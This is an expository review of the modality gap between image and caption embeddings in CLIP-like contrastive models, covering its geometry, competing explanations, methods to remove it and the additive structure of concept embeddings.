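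The gap depends on the evaluation data as well as the model. The model from the largest unfiltered pool had a distance of 0.875 on COCO and 0.961 on ImageNet. One likely reason is that the ImageNet captions all follow one template, which raises c·c and lengthens Δ. A gap vector computed on COCO may therefore not be the right one to subtract from ImageNet embeddings.

### How constant and how orthogonal the offset is

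Zhang and colleagues proposed that the gap is a constant vector from each image's embedding to its caption's embedding, perpendicular to the directions in which images differ from one another and captions differ from one another. If this were exactly true, the embeddings of an image and its caption would be identical except for this vector, which would indicate only the modality.

For individual pairs, the offset has a nearly constant length (1.18, with a standard deviation of 0.03), but its direction varies considerably, with an average cosine of only 0.70 with Δ. This agrees with the earlier calculation that Δ accounts for half of the squared distance, since 0.70² is 0.49. The offset is much closer to constant for whole classes. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the differences over all COCO pairs that show a given kind of object, the average cosine with Δ rose to 0.94. Some increase was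 inevitable, because averaging cancels individual pairs' deviations from Δ. On ImageNet, the class-level cosine was 0.83, so a constant vector leaves about 30 per cent of the squared length unexplained.

To test whether the gap is perpendicular to the variation among images, the team subtracted the mean from each image embedding and computed the cosine between the result and Δ. For CLIP on COCO, the cosines had an average of 0.00 and a standard deviation of 0.06. The average is weak evidence that the gap is perpendicular, because mean-centred embeddings have an average inner product of zero with any fixed vector. The standard deviation is more informative. It would be 1/√512, or 0.044, for a random direction in 512 dimensions, so images vary along the gap at least as much as along a typical direction. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) also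 found cosines near zero across several models and datasets. But they remove the part of the gap vector that lies within the captions' variation before using the vector, because the gap and that variation are not completely orthogonal in practice.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the embeddings have zero mean once the component along Δ is removed. The mean of each remaining coordinate is close to zero, but the mean vector as a whole is not. Its coordinates have a standard deviation of about 0.02, and 512 values of that size make a vector of length 0.02 × √512 = 0.45. The cosines in the table give a similar length, about 0.57. This remaining mean is the same for images and captions, since their means differ only along Δ. Both clouds are therefore displaced from the origin in a common direction, in addition to being separated from each other. Mean-centring removes both displacements,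 while shifting one cloud onto the other removes only the gap.

### A few coordinates and two ellipsoids

The gap vector is concentrated in a few coordinates. Schrodi and colleagues compared each coordinate's mean for images and for captions on COCO. Most coordinates had nearly equal means, but a few differed greatly, and two of these could separate the modalities perfectly. Levi and Gilboa divided each coordinate's difference in means by its combined spread and found nine coordinates in CLIP ViT-B/32 that indicate the modality. Coordinates 93 and 134 were enough for perfect separation, and two coordinates also sufficed in ViT-L/14.

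This finding is compatible with a single offset vector, since a vector can have most of its length in a few entries. The training loss does not fix the axes of the joint space, so the concentration reflects how these particular networks use their coordinates. Schrodi and colleagues also found that the tag coordinates vary a good deal within one modality and hardly at all within the other, which is further evidence that embeddings vary along the gap direction.

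Levi and Gilboa worked with the embeddings before CLIP divides them by their length, where the shape of each cloud is easier to see. They describe each modality as a thin ellipsoidal shell:

- **Thin**, because almost all points lie at a similar distance from their modality's mean. For images this distance averages 7.59, with a standard deviation of about 0.44, and there are no points near the mean itself.
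- **Ellipsoidal and tilted**, because some coordinates vary much more than others and many are correlated.
- **Off-centre**, because the distance from the origin to the mean is 0.94 times the size of the shell for images and 1.03 times for captions.

These ratios agree with the cones that Liang and colleagues measured in 2022. If a cloud's mean lies r times the shell's radius from the origin, the average cosine between two of its points is about r²/(1 + r²). This gives 0.47 for images and 0.51 for captions, the same values as in their study. Projecting the points of an off-centre shell onto the sphere produces a cone. An image's inner product with the mean image embedding is its average cosine with all images, so images near the mean are those that resemble many others. In COCO these are common scenes, and unusual pictures lie further out.

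In all these descriptions, each modality forms its own off-centre cloud and one direction separates the two. They differ on whether the clouds are otherwise copies of each other. Schrodi and colleagues ranked each class's neighbours, once among images and once among texts, and counted the share of class pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order. For unrelated rankings, the share would be half. For CLIP, it was 34 per cent on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but about 50 per cent on CIFAR-100 and three subsets of ImageNet. This is a harsh test, because most of each ranking depends on comparisons between largely unrelated classes, such as whether a trout is nearer to a violin or to a bus. Still, the rankings would match if the text cloud were simply a shifted copy of the image cloud.

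### What a constant shift does to rankings

Suppose we add the same vector v to every candidate caption and leave the images alone. The inner product of image x with caption k becomes

x·(yₖ + v) = x·yₖ + x·v

Adding the same vector v to every caption embedding adds x·v to each caption's inner product with an image embedding x. When CLIP ranks captions for one image, this term is the same for every caption, so the ranking and the softmax probabilities don't change. When CLIP ranks images for one caption, the added term xᵢ·v can differ from image to image, and it cancels only if every image has the same inner product with v. The shift therefore leaves the caption-choosing half of the contrastive loss unchanged but generally changes the image-choosing half.

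Suppose two images are at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and two captions, A and B, are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Let v be (−0.6, 0.6), whose length of 0.85 is close to that of CLIP's gap vector. Adding v to the captions moves A to (0.4, 0.6) and B to (−0.6, 1.6), which have lengths of 0.72 and 1.71.

| | Original | Shifted | Shifted and renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 with caption A | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
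| Image 1 with caption B | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Image 2 with caption A | 0.60 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Image 2 with caption B | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.54 |

After the shift, image 1 still scores 0.20 higher with caption A than with caption B, and image 2 still scores 0.20 higher with caption B than with caption A. But the highest-scoring image for caption A has changed from image 1 to image 2, because v has an inner product of −0.12 with image 1 and 0.12 with image 2.

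Renormalising the captions to length 1 changes the choice of caption too, and image 2 now prefers A. Caption k is divided by its new length, √(1 + ‖v‖² + 2yₖ·v), which is the same for every caption only if yₖ·v is. Ranking by straight-line distance without renormalising requires the same condition, since

‖x − (yₖ + v)‖² = ‖x − yₖ‖² + ‖v‖² − 2x·v + 2yₖ·v

and only the first and last terms depend on the caption. Chowers and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem: moving one modality along a vector orthogonal to its own variation leaves nearest neighbours unchanged. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) warns that a smaller average gap can still change the order of class scores and lower accuracy. By the algebra above, a constant shift of the class captions cannot do this by itself. The change must come from renormalisation, or from a method that moves different captions by different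 amounts or also moves the images. Mean-centring both modalities is an example of the last kind, because subtracting m from the images adds −m·yₖ to caption k's inner product, and this term varies between captions.

For real embeddings, the size of the effect depends on how nearly orthogonal the gap is. CLIP's embeddings of COCO images lie about 0.73 from their mean, and once centred, their cosines with Δ vary by 0.06. Since Δ has length 0.82, adding it to a caption would change the caption's inner products with different images by amounts that vary by about 0.06 × 0.73 × 0.82 = 0.036, or 3.6 points of score at CLIP's temperature. A photograph's inner product with its own caption is on average about 0.15 higher than with a random one, so in an image search the shift would leave most clear matches in place but could easily reorder images with similar scores.

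## Why the gap arises and what happens when it is removed

In an untrained CLIP, the average image embedding is 1.19 from the average caption embedding, and after training the distance is still 0.82. This is surprising because the contrastive loss falls as matching pairs move closer together. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Yi, Douady and Chen, 2025) proves that with unlimited pairs and unrestricted encoders, the loss is lowest when the pairs cover the sphere evenly and every image coincides with its caption, which leaves no gap. Researchers disagree about why the gap persists in real models and whether removing it would improve them.

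### How little the loss gains from closing the gap

In CLIP, a photograph has a cosine of about 0.30 with its own caption and about 0.15 with a random one. Suppose every wrong caption in a batch of 32,768 had a cosine of exactly 0.15. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, each one's logit would be 15 below the right caption's, and the photograph's loss would be log(1 + 32,767·e⁻¹⁵), or 0.01. Moving the photograph onto its caption could therefore lower the loss by at most 0.01. Real captions scatter around 0.15, so near misses keep the actual loss higher. At the starting temperature of 0.07, the same cosines give a loss of 8.25. Chowers and colleagues illustrate this with three pairs of points in a plane, where the loss and its gradient are close to zero as soon as each point's partner is its nearest neighbour in the other modality.

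A gap can even be free. Take a model without one, with unit embeddings u for images and v for captions. Give every image an extra coordinate a and every caption an extra coordinate −a, and shrink the rest to keep the length at 1:

x = (a, √(1−a²) u), y = (−a, √(1−a²) v), so x·y = −a² + (1−a²) u·v

The term −a² is the same for every pair, so it cancels in the softmax. The factor 1−a² shrinks all differences between cosines, but multiplying the temperature by the same factor restores the differences between scores. The new model has a gap of 2a and exactly the same loss. For a gap of 0.82, the factor is 0.83.

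The calculation also works if both modalities get the coordinate +a, which puts them in one shared cone. The loss is therefore the same for one cone as for two, and which arrangement results can depend on where training starts and how it proceeds. The temperature matters too, because OpenAI did not let it fall below 0.01. At that limit, widening the gap makes the model's predictions less confident.

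### Separate cones and the path of training

Liang and colleagues (2022) proposed that training preserves the initial separation between the cones occupied by the two encoders' embeddings. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026) summarises the evidence. When Liang's team moved the image and text embeddings towards each other in a setting with mismatched pairs, the loss rose at low temperatures. It did not rise at higher temperatures or without the mismatched pairs.

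Chowers and colleagues worked out how training could preserve a gap. Gradient descent moves caption yᵢ in the direction

(xᵢ − yᵢ) − Σₖ wₖᵢ (xₖ − yᵢ)

The first term pulls the caption towards its own image. The sum pushes it away from all the images, with most weight on those that currently match it best. The weights add up to (1 + Sᵢ)/2, where Sᵢ is the model's probability for caption i, summed over all images in the batch. While the clouds are small and far apart, every difference xₖ − yᵢ is close to the gap vector Δ, so the caption moves by roughly (1 − Sᵢ)/2 times Δ. Captions on the side facing the images have slightly higher scores with all of them, so their Sᵢ is above 1 and they move away from the images, while captions on the far side have an Sᵢ below 1 and move towards them.

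The clouds of captions and images therefore both flatten along the gap. Once both are flat and every Sᵢ equals 1, the pull and the push along the gap cancel exactly. Training then aligns the pairs in all other directions and leaves the gap unchanged.

The proof's starting conditions are realistic, since the distance between the modalities was much larger than the spread within either one in 50 random initialisations of CLIP. But the proof treats embeddings as points that move freely, whereas an update to a real network's weights moves many embeddings at once. It also assumes that the Sᵢ stay equal to 1 after the clouds have flattened, which was approximately true late in the team's simulations but not at the beginning. Finally, it predicts the same offset for every pair, but the offsets of individual pairs in CLIP have an average cosine of only 0.70 with the gap vector.

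### Training runs that start without a gap

The starting cones don't fully explain the gap, because a gap can form during training even when both towers start in the same cone. In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) trained a CLIP that had an image encoder in both towers, with each matching pair made up of the same photograph twice. Before training, they shifted the second tower's embeddings onto the first's. After 1,200 epochs on 2,048 photographs, the loss had reached zero, but a linear classifier could tell the two towers' embeddings apart with 100 per cent accuracy, up from 50 per cent at the start. They concluded that the loss itself creates the gap, and proposed renaming it the contrastive gap.

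Schrodi and colleagues repeated the experiment with identical starting weights in both towers, and added a version in which the second tower received a randomly cropped photograph half the time. Mager and colleagues also started from identical weights, but trained small networks on handwritten digits, repeating the training at each of 14 fixed temperatures. Each tower received its own distorted view of a digit, with random rotation, cropping and noise.

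| Pairs in training (no gap at the start) | Distance between means afterwards |
|---|---|
| Identical photographs, different weights | 0.06 |
| Identical photographs, identical weights | 0.058 |
| Second photograph cropped half of the time | 0.265 |
| Two distorted views of a digit, temperature 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Two distorted views of a digit, temperature 0.09 | 0.07 |

When the paired inputs were identical photographs, the two towers' embeddings became separable but were less than a tenth as far apart as CLIP's. The relative gap hardly changed, from 0.007 before training to 0.006 after. With cropping, it rose to 0.149. So the loss alone can produce a small separation between two encoders, but a large one requires the paired inputs to differ in content.

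Temperature had a strong effect in the digit experiment. Above about 0.09, the two towers' embeddings overlapped so much that a classifier did no better than chance at telling which tower had produced them. Mager and colleagues attribute this effect to errors that the encoders cannot avoid. If a wrong caption's cosine is 0.05 higher than the right one's, the loss is about 5 at a temperature of 0.01 but far less sensitive to the error at 0.1, where the scores differ by only 0.5. At low temperatures, a model that can't correct such errors can reduce the resulting loss by bringing all its cosines closer together. This explains why the cosines bunch together, but not fully why the clouds separate, since one narrow shared cone would reduce the loss equally well. Towers with separate weights may drift apart because nothing in the loss keeps them close.

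Chowers and colleagues found instead that, in their simulations, a gap that starts at zero stays at zero at every temperature. But their simulations have no encoders, so each point can move freely, every pair can match perfectly, and no unavoidable errors remain. That probably explains the difference, although nobody has tested this directly.

Experiments that start with a gap also give conflicting results on whether training closes it. Fahim and colleagues trained a CLIP with a three-dimensional joint space on 1,000 COCO pairs, and its two cones stretched into arcs, merged into rings and then filled the sphere together. In the simulations of Chowers and colleagues, separate clouds on a three-dimensional sphere kept their gap, but clouds trained at a temperature of 1 merged, and at a temperature of 10 they merged even in 256 dimensions. A low dimension is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient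 for closing the gap. Schrodi and colleagues report that directly optimising 1,000 random pairs of embeddings reduced the relative gap from 0.499 to 0.006. But randomly paired points in a single region give a value of 0.5, so this run probably began with badly matched pairs and no separation between the modalities.

### Captions that leave things out

A photograph of a kitchen might have the caption "a red kettle", but the image encoder cannot determine from the photograph alone that the caption mentions the kettle and not the window. Schrodi and colleagues call this information imbalance and consider it the main cause of the gap. The imbalance limits how close matching pairs can get, and training reduces the loss further by pushing mismatched pairs apart. Because this repulsion acts only between images and texts, it separates the modalities.

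To test this, they made images of digits that vary in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. Every caption named the digit, and they varied how many of the other attributes it listed. The gap shrank as the captions became more complete. With complete captions, training closed the gap even when it was large at the start, so starting with images and texts in separate cones doesn't guarantee a gap after training. They then trained three models on the 12 million web image-text pairs of CC12M, one with whole captions, one with halves and one with quarters. The model trained on whole captions had the smallest gap.

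When captions are vague, several of them fit each image, and a model does best by spreading its probability among them. It can do so by raising the temperature or by shrinking the differences between cosines. Schrodi and colleagues continued training the model from whole captions on quarters of captions, once with a learnable temperature and once with a frozen one. Both runs ended with similarly spread-out predictions, but the gap grew much more with the frozen temperature. The factor 1−a² in the earlier calculation predicts this effect, since a wider gap flattens the predictions at a fixed temperature. The researchers don't claim that the gap causes the change; it may only be a sign of it.

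They also give a small example to show that a gap can be optimal, but the arrangement with a gap came out best there because the search was coarse. Two images and two captions form six training pairs, four correct and two swapped. The model should therefore give the correct caption a probability of 2/3, which at a temperature of 1 requires its cosine to exceed the wrong caption's by log 2, or 0.693. A search over angles in steps of 6 degrees found an arrangement with a gap, in which the cosines differ by 0.692. Placing each image on its caption and the two pairs 72.1 degrees apart gives the exact difference without a gap. The nearest angle in the search was 72 degrees, which gives 0.691.

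Chowers and colleagues give an opposing example in which two images share one caption, and argue that the loss is lowest when all three points coincide. But their loss depends only on the difference between the two images' distances from the caption, so it is equally low whenever those distances are equal, however large they are. Neither example settles the question. Missing information permits a gap, and the digit and CC12M experiments show that it widens the gap in practice.

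Data filtering gives weaker support. Every filter narrowed the gap in the CommonPool models, but one filter reduced the distance between means from 0.733 to 0.346 on the smallest pool and only from 0.875 to 0.849 on the largest. Filters also remove captions that are plainly wrong, so these results don't show how much of the narrowing comes from reducing missing information and how much from removing mismatched pairs.

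### Lost dimensions

Yi and colleagues argue that the starting cones don't cause the gap. They model each modality as a cone of fixed width and prove that the loss is lowest when the two cones share a centre, whatever the temperature. They then consider dimension collapse, where embeddings don't use all the available dimensions. If images lie in one hyperplane through the origin and captions in another, the loss is lowest when the gap equals the smallest angle that the two hyperplanes can form. In CLIP's embeddings of COCO, they found that each modality has directions with almost no variance, and they estimated that the two modalities share 212 dimensions.

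The theorem assumes that the angle between the hyperplanes can't fall to zero, so it doesn't explain why they fail to coincide. Yi and colleagues say the cause of dimension collapse is still an open question, but suspect that information imbalance contributes. Chowers and colleagues show that a lack of dimensions at the start of training is neither necessary nor sufficient for a gap. In their simulations, clouds that started with equal variance in all directions ended with a gap, while clouds that started on a line ended perfectly aligned. But in the runs that kept a gap, each cloud had lost its variance along the gap by the end of training. The process that preserves the gap could therefore also cause this kind of dimension collapse.

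The theory and the experiments differ most on temperature. According to Yi and colleagues, Yaras and colleagues had already connected temperature with the gap in 2024, in a study that also examined mismatched pairs. The theorem on cones contradicts this only if training reaches the minimum, and the digit experiment suggests that at low temperatures it does not. If so, most of the explanations are compatible. Random initial weights put the image and text clouds in different places, and missing information and mismatched pairs leave errors that training can't remove. A low temperature increases the loss from these errors, while closing the gap would reduce the loss only a little. Claims that name a single cause do conflict, since gaps have appeared without separate starting cones and have closed when the cones started apart.

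### Moving the embeddings of a trained model

Comparisons of existing models provide little evidence about whether the gap does harm. Across 98 models, Schrodi and colleagues found that those with larger gaps performed slightly better, but model size and embedding size were more strongly associated with performance. When they compared only models trained on the same data, a larger relative gap was associated with worse performance in seven of ten cases, though most of these associations were not statistically significant.

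Changing the gap within one model is more informative. Yi and colleagues did this in CLIP ViT-B/32 with three methods, none of which retrains the model. The first shifts embeddings along the gap vector and renormalises them. The second deletes the coordinates in which the modalities' means differ most. The third, their own, finds the directions that images and captions share, projects both onto them, and renormalises. The table gives the angle between the mean image and the mean caption on CIFAR-10, followed by zero-shot accuracy in per cent.

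| Method | Angle | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75° | 89.0 | 65.2 | 63.3 |
| Shift | 7° | 81.0 | 54.5 | 60.4 |
| Deleted coordinates | 73° | 14.9 | 6.4 | 49.5 |
| Shared directions | 5° | 86.4 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

All three methods lowered accuracy. In COCO retrieval with ViT-L/14, the right caption came first for 56.1 per cent of images with the original embeddings, 54.1 per cent after the shift, 49.6 per cent after deletion and 55.5 per cent after projection.

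The loss from shifting is unsurprising because Yi and colleagues describe moving the images, which can change how the captions rank. Shifting all the captions by a constant vector leaves their ranking intact. Schrodi and colleagues did nearly this when they added the gap vector to text vectors for single concepts, such as "green". On MIT-States, a dataset of objects in different conditions, the average cosine between these vectors and their image counterparts rose from 0.39 to 0.86, while attribute recognition accuracy barely changed, from 19.74 to 19.70 per cent. The cosines rose because of a component shared by all the concepts, which cannot help to distinguish them.

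Deleting coordinates does more damage because large coordinates affect the normalisation of all the others. In an example from Schrodi and colleagues, an image at (8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.3) has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with its own caption at (5, 0.13, 0.035, 0.02) and 0.975 with a wrong caption at (5, 1.5, 0.7, 0.45). Without the first coordinate, the similarities are 0.822 and 0.917, so the wrong caption becomes the closer match. In CLIP, accuracy fell sharply when the team deleted the first few coordinates, then partly recovered as they deleted more.

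Chowers and colleagues widened and narrowed the gap in several models by shifting the captions by different multiples of the gap vector. Widening it slightly sometimes improved ImageNet classification, while COCO retrieval sometimes worked best with the gap unchanged. Liang and colleagues had also improved results by choosing the best shift for each task. Choosing a shift this way can improve the ranking even if the gap itself does no harm.

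### Robustness to noise

Closing the gap has a clearer benefit when the embeddings are noisy. If noise ε changes caption yₖ, its squared distance from image x changes by

−2(x − yₖ)·ε + ‖ε‖²

The first term grows with the distance between image and caption. Chowers and colleagues therefore shift the captions towards the images along the part of the gap vector that lies outside the captions' variation. This keeps the nearest caption the same and reduces the noise's effect on which caption is chosen. For CLIP on COCO, removing the entire gap would reduce the typical distance between a photograph and its caption from 1.18 to 0.85.

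Robustness, measured as the share of images whose nearest caption stays the same after noise is added, rose steadily as the gap closed, while accuracy without noise stayed the same. This held in several models and on both classification and multiple-choice questions about images. The shifted embeddings were also more robust to being rounded to a small number of values, as people do to save storage. In practice, the part of the gap outside the captions' variation can be small. A looser version of the method also shifts embeddings along directions in which captions vary only slightly, and it raised robustness by up to about 10 per cent while lowering accuracy by less than 1 per cent.

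This benefit depends on ranking captions by Euclidean distance. With inner products, the noise adds x·ε to a caption's score with or without the shift, so the shift doesn't help. The theory doesn't cover rewording, because changing "a photo of a" to "an image of a" moves all the captions in related directions. The shift still improved accuracy on reworded answers in A-OKVQA, a dataset of questions about images.

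### Training against the gap

Retraining can change how captions rank for an image as well as where the image and text clouds sit. Fahim and colleagues added terms to the loss that pull matching pairs together and spread the embeddings over the sphere, both within and between modalities. Mager and colleagues instead changed the negatives, the mismatched pairs in a batch. They swapped the image and text embeddings in a small share of the pairs before computing the loss, so some mismatched pairs consisted of two images or two captions. In CLIP, two random photographs have an average cosine of 0.47, compared with 0.30 for a photograph and its caption. At a temperature of 0.01, an average photograph used as a negative would therefore score 17 points higher than the right caption, and training can remove this penalty only by bringing the modalities together.

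Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on COCO with each loss. The retrieval column gives the percentage of images for which the right caption ranked first.

| Training loss | Distance between means | COCO retrieval | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.88 | 75.8 | 51.9 |
| Standard, temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 49.7 | 15.5 |
| With the terms of Fahim and colleagues | 0.12 | 76.3 | 43.6 |
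| 1 per cent of pairs swapped | 0.12 | 75.8 | 54.0 |
| 5 per cent swapped | 0.08 | 75.7 | 50.7 |
| 50 per cent swapped | 0.05 | 75.2 | 46.3 |

Two of these models have the same distance between means, 0.12, but their ImageNet accuracy differs by more than ten points. The size of the gap therefore can't explain the differences in accuracy, which must come from other changes that each loss makes. Raising the temperature, for example, closes the gap but also reduces the effect of small differences in cosine on the score. A difference of 0.1 in cosine changes the score by 10 points at a temperature of 0.01, but by only 0.14 points at 0.70. Yet the high-temperature model gave by far the best linear probes for COCO's 80 object categories, with a mean average precision of 70 for images, compared with 18 for the standard loss. In the digit experiment, swapping half of the pairs at a temperature of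 0.01 nearly closed the gap but lowered the accuracy of digit probes from 92.2 to 88.1 per cent.

The results for the added terms conflict. Fahim and colleagues reported better zero-shot classification than with the standard loss, whereas Mager and colleagues found lower accuracy on all four datasets they tested. One difference is that Fahim and colleagues replaced CLIP's final projection with a new random one of 32 to 128 dimensions, so their baseline had to relearn its joint space from a small dataset.

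Swapping 1 per cent of pairs beat the standard loss on all four datasets, but all the models compared had already lost accuracy through fine-tuning. The original CLIP ViT-B/32, which cuts images into coarser patches than ViT-B/16, scored 63.3 per cent on ImageNet in Yi and colleagues' tests, against 54.0 for the best fine-tuned model here. More elaborate prompts can explain only part of the difference. The swapped-pair models also started from a temperature of 0.02 instead of 0.01, so their advantage may come partly from the temperature or from forgetting less of the original training. Mager and colleagues have not yet trained a model from scratch with swapped pairs, which would remove the effect of forgetting.

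## How concepts combine by addition within each encoder

The modality gap is the separation between the image and caption clouds. It doesn't affect differences between embeddings within one cloud, because moving the whole cloud shifts every embedding by the same amount. If the step from "a red bike" to "a blue bike" is the same vector as the step from "a red house" to "a blue house", and this holds for other objects too, then colour has one direction for all objects, and we can build the embedding of a new combination by adding vectors.

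Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) looked for this structure in CLIP's captions in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*. They call a set of embeddings decomposable if each one is a sum with one vector for each factor. With colours and objects as the factors,

y(red, bike) = y₀ + u_red + u_bike

Here y₀ is the mean embedding of all the captions in the set. The colour vectors sum to zero, and so do the object vectors. Without this rule the vectors would not be unique, since we could add the same vector to every colour and subtract it from every object. The researchers call these vectors ideal words. An ideal word has meaning only relative to its set, so u_red is the difference between red and the average of the colours included.

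### Computing ideal words by averaging

Real embeddings fit this formula only approximately. In the additive fit with the smallest total squared distance to them, u_red is the average embedding of all captions that contain "red", minus y₀. The vector u_bike is calculated the same way from the captions that contain "bike".

Suppose six captions have the following invented embeddings, which are not scaled to length 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. The embedding of "a green house" does not fit the pattern of the others because the phrase can also mean a greenhouse.

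| | bike | car | house |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | (3, 0) | (3, 3) | (3, 6) |
| green | (1, 0) | (1, 3) | (1, 12) |

The mean of all six captions is (2, 4). The green captions average (1, 5), so u_green is (−1, 1), and the house captions average (2, 9), so u_house is (0, 5). Adding both to the mean gives (1, 10) for "a green house" instead of (1, 12). The odd caption also distorts the fit for ordinary captions such as "a red bike", which is placed at (3, −1) instead of (3, 0).

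Weighted averages reduce this distortion. If "house" gets a weight close to zero, u_red and u_green become (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so colour no longer involves the second coordinate. Trager and colleagues illustrated the effect with Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text vectors. When they computed "green" from several objects, the program drew houses painted green. When they computed it from "house" alone and then strengthened it, the pictures looked more like greenhouses.

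Additivity also reduces the number of vectors a classifier needs. An image's inner product with a sum is the sum of its inner products with the parts, so a classifier can predict the adjective and the noun separately. With 115 adjectives and 245 nouns, it needs 360 vectors instead of 28,175.

### When captions add up exactly

Trager and colleagues proved that exact additivity is equivalent to a statement about the model's probabilities. The theorem has three premises:

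1. Each combination of factors has its own caption, such as "a red bike".
2. The model turns scores into probabilities with a softmax, so the logarithm of a caption's probability is its score plus a term that is the same for every caption.
3. The image embeddings span the joint space, so no direction is perpendicular to all of them.

Under these premises, the caption embeddings are exactly additive if and only if the factors are independent given any image:

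P(red, bike | image) = P(red | image) × P(bike | image)

One half of the proof is immediate. If embeddings add, scores add, and the exponentials in the softmax turn the sum into a product. For the other half, suppose that the factors are independent given every image. Then P(red, bike) × P(blue, house) equals P(blue, bike) × P(red, house), and taking logarithms gives

x · [ y(red, bike) − y(blue, bike) − y(red, house) + y(blue, house) ] = 0

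for every image embedding x. By the third premise, only the zero vector is perpendicular to every image, so the bracket must be zero. The step from blue to red is therefore the same for bikes as for houses. The argument works for any two colours and any two objects, which makes the whole set additive. Without the third premise, captions could depart from additivity in directions that no image uses, and no score would reveal it.

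The theorem uses the model's probabilities, computed over the captions in the set. For a model with optimal scores, which equal the pointwise mutual information, these are the probabilities that would hold if all the captions were equally common. So the rarity of blue bananas in captions does not by itself violate additivity.

Exact independence is still a strict condition, because it applies to unlikely captions too. For a photograph of a red bike, the model's probability for "a blue bike" must exceed that for "a blue house" by exactly the same factor as its probability for "a red bike" exceeds that for "a red house". A photograph of a red bike beside a blue house violates independence more seriously, because the colour depends on which object the caption names.

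Predictions require much less than this. Suppose that, for one image, the same colour scores highest whichever object the caption names, and the same object scores highest whichever colour the caption names. The additive fit then predicts the same combination as the original captions, because averaging over objects cannot change which colour scores highest if it is the same for every object. Trager and colleagues also prove that caption embeddings must be exactly additive if, for image embeddings in every direction on the sphere, the full ranking of each factor's values does not depend on the other factors. CLIP's image embeddings occupy a narrow cone, so they don't meet the requirement of covering every direction.

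### How additive CLIP's captions are

The team tested CLIP ViT-L/14 on MIT-States, which has 115 adjectives and 245 nouns, and on UT Zappos, which has 16 attributes and 12 types of shoe. They compared full captions with ideal words and with "real words", the embeddings of separate captions for the attribute and the object. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Vectors | MIT-States: both right | Attribute | Object | UT Zappos: both right | Attribute | Object |
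|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full captions | 7.7 | 16.2 | 47.8 | 12.4 | 17.1 | 55.7 |
| Real words | 10.0 | 19.3 | 49.3 | 8.4 | 10.3 | 51.0 |
| Ideal words | 11.5 | 21.4 | 50.8 | 10.8 | 19.2 | 55.3 |

Ideal words beat real words in every column, so the averages contain something that a caption for the single word lacks. On MIT-States they also beat the full captions they approximate. Most of the 28,175 combinations never occur in the test images, and averaging probably removes some quirks of odd captions. But all these classifiers are weak, so ideal words could match the full captions' accuracy without closely fitting their vectors.

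The distance between the captions and their additive fit is a more direct test. On MIT-States it averaged 0.23, compared with 0.78 between two captions in the set. The paper describes these figures as squared distances, which would mean the additive fit explains about 41 per cent of the variance. However, its figures for an untrained encoder on UT Zappos, 0.10 and 0.14, don't fit that description, because the average squared error of the best additive fit can't exceed half the average squared distance between pairs. If the figures are plain distances, the fit explains about 80 per cent of the variance for the trained encoder on MIT-States.

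Part of this structure comes from wording alone. The embeddings of captions such as "a photo of a red car" and "a photo of a blue house" form roughly parallel patterns even in a text encoder with random weights, because the captions repeat the same words in the same places. The words "king", "queen", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" share no template, and their embeddings formed a parallel pattern only after training. The same was true of countries and their capitals. Idioms such as "cold shoulder" and "big apple" were less additive than similar phrases with literal meanings.

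Averaging can also reduce the influence of an irrelevant factor. In the Waterbirds dataset, CLIP tends to misclassify land birds as water birds when they appear in front of water. Trager and colleagues combined each bird caption with several background captions and averaged the embeddings. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 45.3 to 64.6 per cent, and average accuracy rose from 84.4 to 88.0. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, the same method raised accuracy on the worst combination of hair colour and gender from 72.8 to 83.9 per cent, but average accuracy fell from 87.6 to 85.5. These gains are possible only because the caption embeddings are not fully additive. If the embeddings were fully additive, the difference between the two bird captions would be the same with any background, and averaging over backgrounds would have no effect.

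Another experiment added image embeddings to caption embeddings. To find photographs of a particular shirt, the team took the embedding of "a person wearing a shirt sitting on a couch", subtracted the mean image embedding of shirts, and added the mean embedding of five photographs of that shirt. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the right photograph always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. The method scored 37.0, against 17.6 for the caption alone and 28.4 for PALAVRA, which trains a new word for each garment. Without subtracting the mean shirt embedding, it scored 22.1. The subtraction cancels the modality gap, leaving the difference between this shirt and an average one. Adding that difference can help only if differences between images at least partly match the corresponding differences between captions.

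### What reliable recombination requires of images

Photographs don't consist of separate words, so additivity among image embeddings needs a different explanation. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) propose one in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They assume that people train linear readouts on some combinations of concepts, such as red cars and blue bikes, and expect them to work on all the others. They require three things:

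- **Divisibility:** for every combination, the space contains a region that the readouts assign to it.
- **Transferability:** readouts trained on any acceptable set of combinations classify all combinations correctly.
- **Stability:** readouts trained on different acceptable sets give the same probabilities for every image.

The theorem covers concepts with two values each and readouts trained by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers. For k concepts, the acceptable sets can be either all those with just over half of the 2ᵏ combinations, or all those made up of one starting combination and the k others that differ from it in a single concept. If the three requirements hold, the image embeddings must be exactly additive, and the step that changes one concept must be perpendicular to the step that changes any other. Uselis and colleagues also prove that embeddings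 with this geometry meet the requirements.

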